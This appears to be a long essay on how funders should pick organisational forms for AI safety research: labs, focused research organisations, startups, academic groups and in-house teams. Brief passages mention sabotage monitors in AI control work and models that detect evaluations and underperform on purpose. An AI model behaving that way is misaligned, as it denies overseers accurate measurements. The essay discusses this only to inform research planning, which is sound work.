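# Choosing an Organisational Form for AI Safety Research: Industrial Laboratories, Focused Research Organisations, Startups, Academic Groups and In-House Teams

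## The five organisational forms and the decision between them

AI safety research is technical work meant to keep future AI systems from having "large unintended negative effects on the world", in the words of Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). Professors and their students, the companies that train the largest models, nonprofits and small firms all do this research. A funder, founder or research director with a particular safety problem in mind has to decide who should work on it.

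One funder can support very different organisational forms. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes several recent grants by Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder in the field. It gave $160 million to start Resolution, a large new organisation working on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). It approved more than $70 million over two years to enlarge Redwood Research, an existing technical lab. Twelve days after the first conversation, it also put an initial $10 million into an institute that the Fields Medallist Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to draw top mathematicians into safety work. Each grant backs an organisation as well as a research topic, and a wrong choice is hard to undo because organisations are slow to build and awkward to close.

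### The five forms

An industrial research laboratory is large, long-lived and steadily funded, and houses theory, experiment and development together. Bell Labs is the usual model. AT&T, the American telephone company, and its manufacturing arm Western Electric set it up in 1925 as equal owners, and it began with 3,600 engineers, scientists and support staff. Bell had a practical problem to work on, long-distance telephony, and a supply of trained physicists. According to Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great*, many of Robert Millikan's doctoral students at the University of Chicago went straight into the Bell System, including Frank Jewett, the laboratory's first president. No independent safety organisation is close to that size. Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, is probably the nearest in ambition.

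A focused research organisation (FRO) is a time-limited nonprofit, run like a startup, that builds one tool, dataset or technology as a public good. Adam Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research in 2021 to launch such organisations. Their *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (2025) gives the dimensions they looked for: 10 to 30 full-time staff, $20–50 million, and three to seven years. FROs are meant to fill a gap between universities and companies. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argues that academic careers discourage medium and large teams and any project unlikely to yield papers, while a company has little reason to build something it must then give away. Few FROs work on AI safety so far. A joint call by Convergent Research and ARIA, a British government research agency, drew nearly 100 applications, and the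 themes of the five teams selected included hardware for governing AI.

A startup-style team is a small, founder-led organisation that sets its own direction and raises money in stages. In 2025 Redwood Research had about ten people on technical safety work, Apollo Research about 19 and METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, about 31. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI had more than $30 million in commitments from several funders for 2025. The amount of funding can differ greatly between stages. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's call for new founders, starts at $200,000 to $2 million and ends with a "scale" stage of $20 million to more than $200 million.

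An academic group is a university professor's team of students and postdoctoral researchers, funded mostly by grants. Most groups known for safety work have between three and 15 people, and their grants are also small. Manifund describes a 2026 funding call on multi-agent safety from Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others, with two tiers of awards, up to $300,000 and up to $1 million, each for one or two years.

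An in-house safety team is a safety research or engineering team employed by a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Arb Research lists 13 such teams at Anthropic alone, working on subjects from interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) to the welfare of the models. It also estimates that safety staff make up less than 5% of the workforce at each of the five large developers it covers. Management only partly chooses what these teams study, at least at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that he "very rarely" gets to have anybody work on anything.

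Philanthropists do not normally pay for in-house teams, which matter to an outside funder mainly as the work that will happen anyway. The developers themselves do not regard this work as enough. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces a $7.5 million commitment to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research, on the grounds that no single organisation could make advanced AI safe and beneficial.

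In-house researchers have more access to models than nearly everyone else. They can study a model before its release and can sometimes change how the company trains it. Outsiders mostly work with models any customer can pay to use, or with open-weight models, which anyone can download. This has begun to change. Rodriguez (2026) notes in *It's still up to us in 2027* that Anthropic and OpenAI now let independent evaluators test their models and see some of what the companies are doing.

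The table gives the typical case for each form. Exceptions are easy to find, and the sizes are rough.

| Form | Source of money | Usual size | Lifespan | Who picks the problems | What counts as success | Access to frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial research laboratory | A parent company or another steady backer | Hundreds to thousands | Decades | Research managers and senior scientists, within the owner's field | Discoveries, and technology the owner can use | As good as the owner's; limited if independent |
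| Focused research organisation | Philanthropy or government, mostly raised at the start | 10–30 | 3–7 years | Founders and funders, before launch | A tool or dataset that other researchers adopt | Public models, or more by agreement |
| Startup-style team | Grants or investment, in stages | A handful to several dozen | Open-ended, if the next round comes | Founders | Results that win users and further funding | Public models; more for some evaluators |
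| Academic group | Grants | 3–15 | Up to the professor's whole career, on short grants | The professor, within what grants will cover | Papers and trained researchers | Mostly public and open-weight models |
| In-house safety team | The developer's own budget | Dozens to over 100 per company | As long as management wants it | Company managers and senior researchers | Safer models, and methods the developer uses | Unreleased models and their internals |

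Legal status is not in the table because it is a separate choice. A startup-style team can be a charity or a company. In-house teams sit inside public benefit corporations at Anthropic and OpenAI, and inside ordinary for-profit groups at Google and Meta. The standard FRO is a nonprofit, but in an interview, Enduring Planet's *Breaking scientific barriers with a Focused Research Organization*, Gamick said that one could also be a for-profit or a unit within a larger organisation. Gamick cited DeepMind's AlphaFold team, which worked on predicting the shapes of proteins, as close to an example. Gamick thinks the choice should depend on what the funders want, what suits the technology and what will keep the organisation to its mission.

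Funders can support both nonprofits and for-profit companies. Manifund reports that Halcyon Futures, an incubator, offers nonprofits seed grants of up to $3 million and also makes venture investments of up to $5 million, sometimes much more. Coefficient Giving also invests in for-profit safety companies, but by default it and its main funding partner donate their shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they have no financial interest in companies affected by the AI policy work Coefficient funds. An investor who keeps shares has to manage that conflict of interest, whatever form the organisation takes.

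### Two kinds of problem

The choice of form depends largely on the research problem. Alignment theory, for example, is preparadigmatic, meaning that its researchers do not yet agree on the right concepts, methods or tests of success. Nobody has settled what would justify high confidence that a system more capable than its makers will do what they intend, and Resolution's founders approach the question in quite different ways. Irving has worked on debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge, while the group from the research nonprofit Timaeus uses singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn.

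An engineering-heavy problem has an agreed goal and an agreed test, and most of the work is skilled building, running and checking. One example is developing a monitor that watches an AI agent for sabotage. Researchers can tell an agent to sabotage its task, count how often the monitor detects it, and then improve the monitor. Arb Research classifies this line of work, known as AI control, as engineering.

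*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) separates problems along similar lines, on the view that different types call for different responses. One of its categories covers problems that lack scientific or technical consensus, and another covers conflicts between AI safety practice and established risk management. Some problems are hard to classify. Unlearning, the removal of dangerous knowledge from a trained model, looks like engineering, but according to one critique that Arb Research cites, the existing evaluations of it are inconclusive. If that is right, nobody can yet tell when the work is done, and classifying such problems requires more than knowing the job titles of the people working on them.

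Organisations differ in the same way. The Federation of American Scientists contrasts projects that build one system toward a set goal with open-ended institutes, which gather talented people around a broad problem and leave room for unplanned discoveries. An FRO is the first kind. Convergent Research's *About FROs* calls an FRO's products "technically ambitious and engineering-heavy" and says each team pursues measurable milestones fixed in advance. A group that cannot yet define success will struggle to write those milestones honestly, but may write them anyway because its grant depends on them.

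### Money and people in 2026

The choice of form mattered less a few years ago, because there was too little money to build most of the five forms. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building (recruiting and training new people) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. By September 2026 it was on track to commit more than $1 billion for the year. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

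Other funders are growing as well. The figures in Manifund's digest, across all the funders with an entry, add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion or so for 2026. Both totals are rough, because many entries are best guesses and some money is counted twice as it passes through two funders. The 2026 total also includes an estimated $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had published no list of its AI resilience grants by November. Still, double counting can't explain a threefold rise. Far more money could follow. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, starts from Nan Ransohoff's estimate of roughly $370 billion in philanthropic assets, enough for $37–100 billion a year across all causes, and asks how much of it could reach AI safety and how much the field could use well.

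The number of people has grown much more slowly. A count from September 2025 came to about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTE, the work of one person employed full time), compared with 400 in 2022. About 600 were in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. Technical staff had grown by an average of about 21% a year.

That count is almost certainly too low. It covers organisations known for safety work and misses many academics who do relevant research under another name. It also includes only 85 technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined. There seems to be no full recount for 2026, but Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a Bloomberg column from early 2026, reports a newer partial estimate of 373 safety staff at those three companies and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, with 119 at Anthropic. The research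 firm Glass.ai produced the estimate by searching LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It counted broadly, including fellows on temporary contracts and people who report bugs for a reward. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low and declined to supply their own.

Putting Glass.ai's figure in place of the 85 would lift the total for the field to roughly 1,400. A looser definition would lift it further: Arb Research puts more than 500 FTE, "in some sense", on what it calls iterative alignment, which means nudging a model's behaviour by optimising its output. At most developers that work falls to the post-training teams, which refine a model after its main training run. Whichever total is nearest, the mismatch in growth remains. Coefficient Giving's commitments will nearly triple in a year in which, on the old trend, technical headcount would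 rise by about a fifth. (Commitments are not spending, and several of the big grants cover two or three years, so the true gap is smaller than this suggests.)

A funder therefore needs to know each organisation's absorptive capacity, which is the amount of new staff or money it can take on in a given time without its useful output per person or per dollar falling sharply. Rodriguez reports that many safety organisations cannot grow as fast as they need to because they cannot find the right people, even though substantial funding is available for good projects. Part of the reason is a shortage of senior researchers to supervise newcomers. Growth is also slow because organisations need months to hire and plan. Coefficient Giving gives this delay as a reason to pay now, since a dollar today is worth more to these organisations than a dollar in two years.

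An organisation can sometimes use much more money without a proportionate increase in staff. Redwood's grant is about $35 million a year, for an organisation that had around ten technical staff in the 2025 count. Some of that will go on hiring, but Coefficient Giving also encourages its grantees to budget more for salaries and for computing, which AI agents can now use to do research work. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the new organisation already expects to need more computing, more people or both, and more money to pay for them.

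Funders face the same limit. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its impact, and it has cut the approvals for a typical grant to one person besides the lead investigator. Small grants take up a lot of staff time. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes fast grants to individuals and new projects, had made 1,276 grants by November 2026. They totalled $9.15 million, about a seventeenth of what Resolution received in one decision. A funder limited more by staff time than by money will tend to favour large grants, and therefore the forms that can accept them, even where a professor and four students would suit the problem better.

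## How to tell what kind of safety problem it is

The choice between a professor with four students and a large organisation depends mainly on whether researchers agree about what a solution to the problem would look like. Alignment researchers often call their field "preparadigmatic", meaning that they do not agree. The term comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, and people who use it today draw conflicting advice from it.

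### Kuhn on science before a paradigm

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn used "paradigm" for a concrete achievement, such as Newton's work on motion, that later researchers accept as a model for their own work. The chapter *The Route to Normal Science* describes research without a paradigm, using the example of electricity in the early eighteenth century. Nearly every important experimenter had a separate theory. Some took attraction as basic and treated repulsion as a mechanical side effect. Others treated the two as equally basic, and still others started from conduction and thought of electricity as a fluid. They read one another's work, but nobody could take the foundations for granted, so each writer started from the beginning. They also did not agree on which facts mattered. Almost none of the early accounts mention that chaff, once attracted to a rubbed glass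 rod, bounces off again. The effect seemed mechanical, and people recognised it as electrical repulsion only later.

The fluid theorists ended the deadlock. They thought that electricity, as a fluid, could be bottled, and their attempts to bottle it led to the Leyden jar, a device that stores charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar won over most of the field, although his theory still could not explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Electricians then stopped arguing about fundamentals, built specialised equipment and wrote short articles for one another. Kuhn called this kind of work normal science.

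According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn*, an accepted achievement suggests new puzzles to later researchers, suggests how to attack them, and gives a standard for judging the answers. A puzzle in this sense has an assured solution and rules about what counts as one. Kuhn's *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving* gives a cure for cancer and a lasting peace as examples of problems that often fail this test. The distinction matters when planning a research group because a manager can give a puzzle to a new recruit and tell six months later whether the recruit has solved it.

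### How alignment researchers use the word

In alignment, "preparadigmatic" usually means that researchers haven't agreed on what the problem is, let alone how to solve it. Some conclude that they should spend a lot of time explaining their concepts and strategies to each other to develop a shared view.

Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, thinks this misreads Kuhn. One school of electricity won by solving a problem that its rivals also cared about, not by negotiating a compromise. On Kwa's reading, researchers should find out which problems other camps consider important and solve one using their own approach. The history of the Leyden jar supports him. But Kuhn (1962) also warned that schools which disagree about what counts as a problem and what counts as a solution will "inevitably talk through each other". Kwa's advice therefore works only if the camps share at least one problem, which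 a funder can check by asking them.

A different objection is that Kuhn's cases are the wrong ones to learn from. Physicists may disagree about what it means to explain something. AI safety researchers are trying to build a very capable AI system that is good for humanity, and they disagree much more about the means than about the end. On this view, the Apollo programme is a better precedent than Franklin's work on electricity. Kuhn made a related exception for medicine, technology and law. Because these fields exist to meet a social need, they can have journals and societies before they have a paradigm. Dean Ball's essay *The Beauty of Something Grown* draws another parallel, with steam engines. People knew for a long time that the engines worked without understanding how, and thermodynamics grew out of the effort to explain them.

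I find the comparison only partly reassuring.

Agreeing on a goal helps only when people can also tell whether they have reached it. When a badly made boiler bursts, its maker learns from the accident, but developers get no such warning from a model that behaves well in every test and badly a year later.

Even within one specialty, researchers disagree about whether the work is preparadigmatic. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the internal computations behind a model's behaviour. Lee Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that it took its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience, so it has always had a paradigm. Sharkey divides that paradigm into two "waves", or smaller paradigms, and thinks the second, which began around 2022, is in crisis, Kuhn's term for the point at which too many results fail to fit. Sharkey also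 grants that someone who sees the specialty as a branch of machine learning could fairly call it preparadigmatic. Either way, researchers lack a trusted test of success, so the label matters little to a funder and narrower questions are more useful.

### Five questions to ask

1. Do competent people agree on what success would look like? One way to check is to ask researchers from rival camps to write down, separately, a result that would satisfy them, and then compare the answers. Engineers face the same issue when they design a surgical robot. They must first settle which tools it has to hold and how far its arm has to move, and if they get this wrong, even the best design will be useless.

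2. Can the work be split into parts that fit together later? Ordinary AI development splits well, because a better source of training data usually helps whichever optimiser or chip another team has chosen. In alignment theory, one person's change to a definition can undo a colleague's work.

3. How soon does an experiment show an error? The errors that count here include a mistaken method as well as a bug in the code. A team that finds its mistakes in a day can try hundreds of ideas in the time another team needs to discover that its first idea was wrong.

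4. Does the work need frontier models or a company's production systems? If it does, most outsiders can't do it without an agreement with a developer.

5. Would anyone pay for the result? A developer, a government or an ordinary customer might. If nobody would, the work depends on grants, however well defined it is.

The first three answers show whether a problem is preparadigmatic or engineering-heavy. The other two help determine who could do the work and who should fund it. A "no" to the first question should usually outweigh a "yes" to the next two, because quick experiments and tidy modules are of little use if together they produce the wrong thing.

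### Four problems classified

The table applies the questions to four problems. The answers are judgements, and some of them could change within a year.

| Question | Theory of how trained models generalise | Interpretability | Dangerous-capability evaluation | Formally verified software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on success? | No | Only for some narrow tasks | Mostly, but not on how much ability is dangerous | Yes, once the specification is fixed |
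| Parts that fit together? | Few | Some | Yes, by subject and task | Yes, by module |
| Time to see an error | Days in small models, perhaps years in frontier ones | Hours for a failed experiment, a year or more for a flawed method | Hours for a scoring bug, months for an ability the testers missed | Seconds to hours for a bad proof, far longer for a bad specification |
| Frontier access needed? | Seldom at first | For some of the work | Usually | Only for a developer's own software |
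| Anyone to pay? | Few besides philanthropists | Some developers and investors | Developers and governments | Some industries, for their own code |
| Type | Preparadigmatic | Mixed | Mostly engineering-heavy | Engineering-heavy |

A theory of generalisation would predict how a model will behave on inputs unlike those it learned from. A developer with a good theory could say in advance whether a model that is honest in tests will be honest elsewhere. *Position* (2026), which calls for a science of AI built on the study of training, takes its criteria for good scientific practice from Kuhn, including accurate prediction and internal consistency. It concludes that judging AI research by these criteria makes little sense at present, because most of that research does not aim at theories that predict results across different experiments. Researchers therefore have no accepted example to follow.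 A theorem about one mathematical picture of learning may also be useless to someone who starts from another. Researchers can test theories on small networks with little compute, but a law that holds in them may fail in a frontier model.

Interpretability is harder to classify. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) reports that the field has no widely accepted benchmarks and that different methods pursue different objectives. Researchers who build sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler "features", measure how well the features reconstruct that activity and how few are active at once. Researchers who trace circuits, the connected components behind a behaviour, care more about faithfulness to the model, coverage or the amount of computation needed. Different kinds of improvement are often hard to compare. Researchers also have not settled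 what it means to understand a network, since several explanations can fit the same behaviour.

Daniel Tan's *mech interp lacks good paradigms* illustrates the difficulty with a joke about physics. Someone studying a gas finds a quantity that rises when the gas gets warmer, and also when two separate gases mix. They don't have the concept of entropy, which explains both increases, so they conclude that the quantity stands for two unrelated things.

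Feedback in interpretability is quick for small errors and slow for large ones. Barez and colleagues point out that its tools can fail silently. For example, a steering vector, an adjustment to a model's internal activity meant to change its behaviour, can stop working without producing an error message. Much of the work can use open-weight models, but the computing power needed rises steeply with model size. Training one kind of analysis tool on a model with nine billion parameters can take thousands of GPU hours.

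Interpretability is still unsettled, as shown by a 2026 dispute that would have left specialists less to argue about if they had an agreed test. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability startup, announced that networks are much easier to read than most researchers had thought. In preliminary audits of an open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of the units examined had one main job. An OpenAI employee wrote that alignment could now start to become a "normal science". Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* calls the work important but the excitement overdone, and notes that the two figures in the apparent jump from 1.7% to 90% are not comparable. It also quotes an observer who saw OpenAI staff outside the specialty celebrating while interpretability researchers called the result "fine".

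Dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could, for example, help a novice make a pathogen or break into a computer network. Researchers broadly agree on the method, which is to give the model realistic tasks and suitable tools, then score the results. Separate teams can write the biology and hacking tasks. Researchers agree less about what score indicates that a model is dangerous, or how to show that a model that failed really lacks the ability. A model may fail because it was prompted poorly, or because it detected the test and underperformed. Testers usually need access to the model before its release, sometimes in a version trained not to refuse. Developers and governments both have reasons to fund this work, though developers also have a stake in the results.

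Formally verified software comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a written specification. A program such as the Lean theorem prover checks the proof, which makes this one of the clearest tests in research. Engineers can divide the code into modules, state what each must do and prove them separately. The weak point is the specification, because if it describes the wrong property, even a perfect proof gives no protection. No one can yet specify "does what people intend", so this work applies much more to the software around a model, such as access controls, than to the model itself. Makers of chips or aircraft may pay to verify their own code, but a free library that everyone uses has no obvious customer to pay for verification.

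### The pull of tractable problems

If researchers can choose between these kinds of problem, many will choose the ones where they can make visible progress. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* that most of the field has already done this. Wentworth compares safety researchers to a drunk who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

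The main mechanism is selection. Wentworth imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people cannot check. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, sees no way to make progress on it, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, produces some modest results and carries on. Funders keep paying him because they can easily see that he has produced something, but can hardly measure whether it matters. When such decisions are repeated across a field, it fills with people working on easy problems. Irving's earlier work was also on debate, so the argument is directly relevant to a grant as large as Resolution's.

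Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. A researcher who reaches the hard part of a problem often sees no first step, turns back to an easier version and then rationalises doing so. As a remedy, Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc and letting them form a community mostly separate from the existing one.

Wentworth assumes, without trying to prove, that most current work is misdirected, and allows that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. The selection story explains why easy problems attract people and money. That is a useful warning to funders, but it would apply equally to a field that was doing well.

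Kwa, drawing on Kuhn, replies that if a paradigm comes from solving problems that everyone recognises, someone has to start with a problem that can be solved. The theorists who treated electricity as a fluid focused on conduction and explained attraction and repulsion poorly, but their narrow focus still led to the Leyden jar. Other critics doubt that every field has a hard central problem. They say progress in medicine and computer chess comes mostly from many small improvements that combine easily. Defenders of Wentworth's position answer that such fields solved their central problems long ago, and that small improvements to today's safety methods may not still work if AI systems start to work differently.

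In *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, Kuhn also warns that a paradigm can insulate a scientific community from socially important problems that its tools cannot express. A field could therefore agree on tests, publish steadily and still neglect the problem its funders care about most.

To help decide between the two views, funders could have independent readers judge the quality of past projects without seeing how many papers they produced. If good work on hard problems lost its funding as often as bad work did, Wentworth's selection story would look right. It would also gain support if methods that succeed on one generation of models kept failing on the next. Kwa's view would gain support if rival camps named the problems they wanted solved and later changed their plans because an outsider had solved one. The muted reaction of specialists to Cammarata's announcement suggests that it has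 not yet had that effect.

The history of sparse autoencoders, which Scott Alexander tells in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, fits both accounts. After a breakthrough in 2023, tens of millions of dollars went into the field. By 2024–2025, different teams were getting different maps of the same model, and the maps generally did no better than simpler methods on practical tasks such as lie detection. Researchers had crowded onto a technique that gave visible results, as Wentworth would expect. But within about two years they stopped treating it as the one answer, largely because it failed at tasks whose results they could check.

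### How a problem changes type

A preparadigmatic problem can become partly engineering-heavy when someone breaks off a piece with an agreed test. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda says the interpretability team he leads at Google DeepMind now works on proxy tasks, which are smaller tasks that stand in for the real goal and can be tested on today's models. For example, researchers have no agreed way to tell whether they understand a model, but they can agree on how to check whether a technique detects that the model has recognised it is being tested. The harder question remains because success on a proxy task may not carry over to a later model.

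Decomposition can also concentrate the difficulty in one part. For example, researchers might divide alignment into two tasks. One is to build a system that, given any goal stated in mathematics, finds a better solution than any person or organisation could. The other is to state human values in mathematics. The first task has a clear test, and a large team could work towards it. The second contains nearly everything that people disagreed about before. Before funding the parts, a funder should ask whether solving all of them would solve the original problem, and which part contains the disagreement. Choosing where to divide the problem is also a research judgement, which no test can settle in advance.

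Problems can also move the other way. In Sharkey's history of interpretability, researchers spent the years after 2022 doing normal science, improving sparse autoencoders and fixing their known faults, but the faults accumulated. Larger dictionaries of features split up what smaller ones had shown as single features, and nobody could define a feature satisfactorily. Capability evaluation could follow the same path if models become good at recognising tests. A classification made when a grant starts may therefore be wrong by the time the grant is up for renewal.

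A funder who treats a preparadigmatic problem as engineering pays for scale too early. Paying for engineers, computing and milestones commits the group to one method before anyone knows whether it works. The group may then report steady improvement on a measure that has little to do with safety. Researchers learned a good deal about where sparse autoencoders fail, so the money spent on them was not all wasted, but a smaller programme might have been enough to learn this. Barez and colleagues advise investors to estimate how much a large interpretability project would improve safety, compared with other uses of the money, before funding it.

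The opposite mistake is to fund engineering as if it were open-ended research. Five small groups might each build their own software for testing dangerous capabilities, publish a paper about it and move on, leaving nobody to maintain any of it. Senior researchers, who are already scarce, would spend years on work that engineers could do. AI agents could increasingly do it too, given their success at fixing well-specified safety failures. This waste is harder to notice than a failed large project because each group has a published paper and a working prototype.

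## Estimating how many people and how much money a group can absorb

A group with a suitable problem can still fail to use a large grant well. It may have too few senior people to supervise newcomers, or its extra staff may spend too much time coordinating. The funder may have nobody free to investigate the grant. The group can grow only as fast as the tightest of these three limits allows, so relaxing the other two achieves little.

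### Supervision

MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs junior researchers with experienced mentors, has published the most useful recent evidence on supervision. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. MATS used its own knowledge of the field to choose the organisations, which included AI labs, nonprofits, safety companies, think tanks, funders and government bodies.

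The technical organisations were short of people who could supervise. Even when they had the money to hire, they were limited by how many juniors each research lead could mentor well. Most therefore looked for people who needed little supervision. They gave most weight to having worked with a candidate or to a trusted colleague's recommendation, and much less to credentials or even publications. One complaint was that "every professor says their students are brilliant", so ordinary academic references counted for little.

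Some larger organisations had the capacity to take on more people, but internal rules on headcount stopped them. A donor can do little about that, since a manager with time to supervise still needs permission to hire.

Teichman did all the interviews, analysed them and wrote the report, which MATS describes as a synthesis of impressions and not a quantitative study. It doesn't include a count of the interviewees who reported each problem, and it draws on fewer interviews about governance than about technical work. MATS also has a stake in one of the conclusions, that fellowships are a crucial route into jobs. The reported shortage of supervisors is easier to believe because it fits Rodriguez's account of organisations that have funding but can't find the right people.

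Junior researchers are plentiful by comparison. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on the subject, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. That exceeds recent counts of the whole field, which range from 1,100 to 1,400 people, although some people attend more than one programme. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and many leave places unfilled. MATS is moving to three cohorts a year. For summer 2026 it had about 2,200 applicants and made about 120 offers. A typical cohort has around 100 mentors, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, so each mentor has little more than one fellow on average.

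Some of the people turned away would probably have done well. MATS (2026) analysed several cohorts and found that the information in applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. A standard coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them afterwards. However, mentors rated only people who had been admitted, which makes any test look less useful than it would across all applicants. Employers who require a trusted endorsement are responding to the same uncertainty, but they also exclude people who have never had the chance to earn one.

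### A model of growth through supervision

A simple model shows how a shortage of research leads limits growth. If each lead supervises *m* juniors, a share *p* of juniors become leads each year, and a share *d* of leads leave each year, then a group with *L* leads gains *mpL* leads a year and loses *dL*. The number of leads therefore grows at a yearly rate of *mp* − *d*. Total staff grow at the same rate if the ratio of juniors to leads stays the same.

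If *m* = 3, *p* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.15, the group can grow by 0.6 − 0.15, or 45% a year. The three inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for the field. A group with 10 leads and 30 juniors would promote six juniors and lose one or two leads, ending the year with between 14 and 15 leads. It would hire about 20 juniors to restore the ratio of three juniors per lead, and its total staff would go from 40 to 58.

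Growth of 45% a year is fast for a research organisation, but much slower than the recent growth in funding. At that rate, a group takes three years to triple in size, while total funding for the field is set to more than triple between 2025 and 2026.

| Values used | Growth in leads per year | Years for leads to double |
|---|---|---|
| *m* = 3, *p* = 0.2, *d* = 0.15 | 45% | 1.9 |
| Two juniors per lead | 25% | 3.1 |
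| Five juniors per lead | 85% | 1.1 |
| 10% of juniors become leads | 15% | 5.0 |
| 30% of juniors become leads | 75% | 1.2 |
| 5% of leads depart | 55% | 1.6 |
| 30% of leads depart | 30% | 2.6 |

Each row after the first changes one value and keeps the other two. With three juniors per lead, raising the promotion rate by one percentage point adds three points to growth, while cutting the departure rate by one point adds only one. If only 5% of juniors become leads each year, the group stops growing. For the group to triple in a year through supervision alone, at the original promotion and departure rates, each lead would need almost 11 juniors.

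Taking on more juniors is less effective than the table implies, because a lead with five juniors has less time for each. If going from three juniors per lead to five cuts the promotion rate from 20% to 12%, the number of leads grows by 45%, the same as with three, but the payroll is larger. If the rate falls to 8%, growth drops to 25%.

The starting values may also be too generous. Technical headcount in the field has grown by about 21% a year. With three juniors per lead and 15% annual departures, that corresponds to an annual promotion rate of 12%, or an average wait of about eight years to become a lead. But money was scarcer in those years, so funding rather than supervision may have limited growth.

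The values should differ with the kind of problem. In alignment theory, a lead may manage only two juniors, and few of them will quickly learn to choose a direction when nobody agrees on what success looks like. With a promotion rate of 10%, the number of leads would grow by 5% a year. A lead building tests for dangerous capabilities could perhaps supervise six people, because much of the work is clearly specified. Even at a promotion rate of 15%, the number of leads would grow by 75% a year. These numbers are guesses, but they suggest why a funder's experience with evaluation teams is a poor guide to how fast a theory group can grow.

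A group can also recruit leads from outside. If it has ten leads, recruiting two more adds 20 percentage points to its growth for the year. Hiring from another safety organisation adds nothing to the field as a whole, but hiring a physicist or an experienced software engineer from elsewhere does add to it. Support staff can also help. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that a good research manager need not be a great researcher, and that hiring a head of operations may let an organisation take on several more researchers. But senior operations staff are also scarce. AI agents could change the ratio again by doing some of the work that juniors do now.

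A funder can get rough values for a particular group by asking how many people there choose their own research direction, how many juniors each of them supervises, and who has been promoted or has left in the past two years. If the group has never promoted a junior to lead, the funder has to take its projected promotion rate on trust.

### Coordination

Even a group with enough supervisors can lose much of what it gains from new staff. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, gave the classic account in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Brooks's law, which he called an outrageous oversimplification, holds that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later".

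Suppose three programmers are expected to finish a job in four months, but the first quarter of it takes them two. Nine person-months of work remain and two months are left, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the next month training them. Dividing the job five ways instead of three also wastes some finished work and lengthens testing. At the end of the third month, the five trained people have one month left to do more than seven person-months of work. The project finishes as late as it would have without the extra staff.

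The effort of training grows in proportion to the number of newcomers, but the effort of communication can grow much faster. If everyone must coordinate with everyone else, a group of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who must coordinate. That is 45 pairs for 10 people, 780 for 40 and 3,160 for 80, so doubling a group from 40 to 80 roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

Few groups work like that, and those that can divide their work avoid most of the coordination. Suppose 80 people form eight teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk across teams. There are then 360 pairs within teams and 28 between leaders, a total of 388, which is about an eighth of the 3,160 pairs if everyone talked to everyone. This works as long as one team can change its part without disrupting the others, which is usually possible in capability testing but often impossible in alignment theory.

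Brooks's rule was that the number of independent subtasks limits how many people a project can use. A funder can apply it by asking a group to list the pieces of work that could go ahead even if all the others changed. If a group wants funding for 40 people but can list only four such pieces, it probably needs a smaller grant or a better plan.

Some evidence from software projects suggests that output per person falls as teams grow. In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) studied 201 open-source projects on GitHub with more than 100,000 developers in total. They found a strong negative relationship between team size and output per person, which they could explain by changes in who edited whose code. Some earlier studies found the opposite, but Gote and colleagues showed that careless selection of projects or measures can make the relationship wrongly appear positive.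 Many open-source contributors are occasional volunteers, so the size of the effect may be different for a salaried research team. Total output can also keep rising while output per person falls, and a funder with more money than time may accept that.

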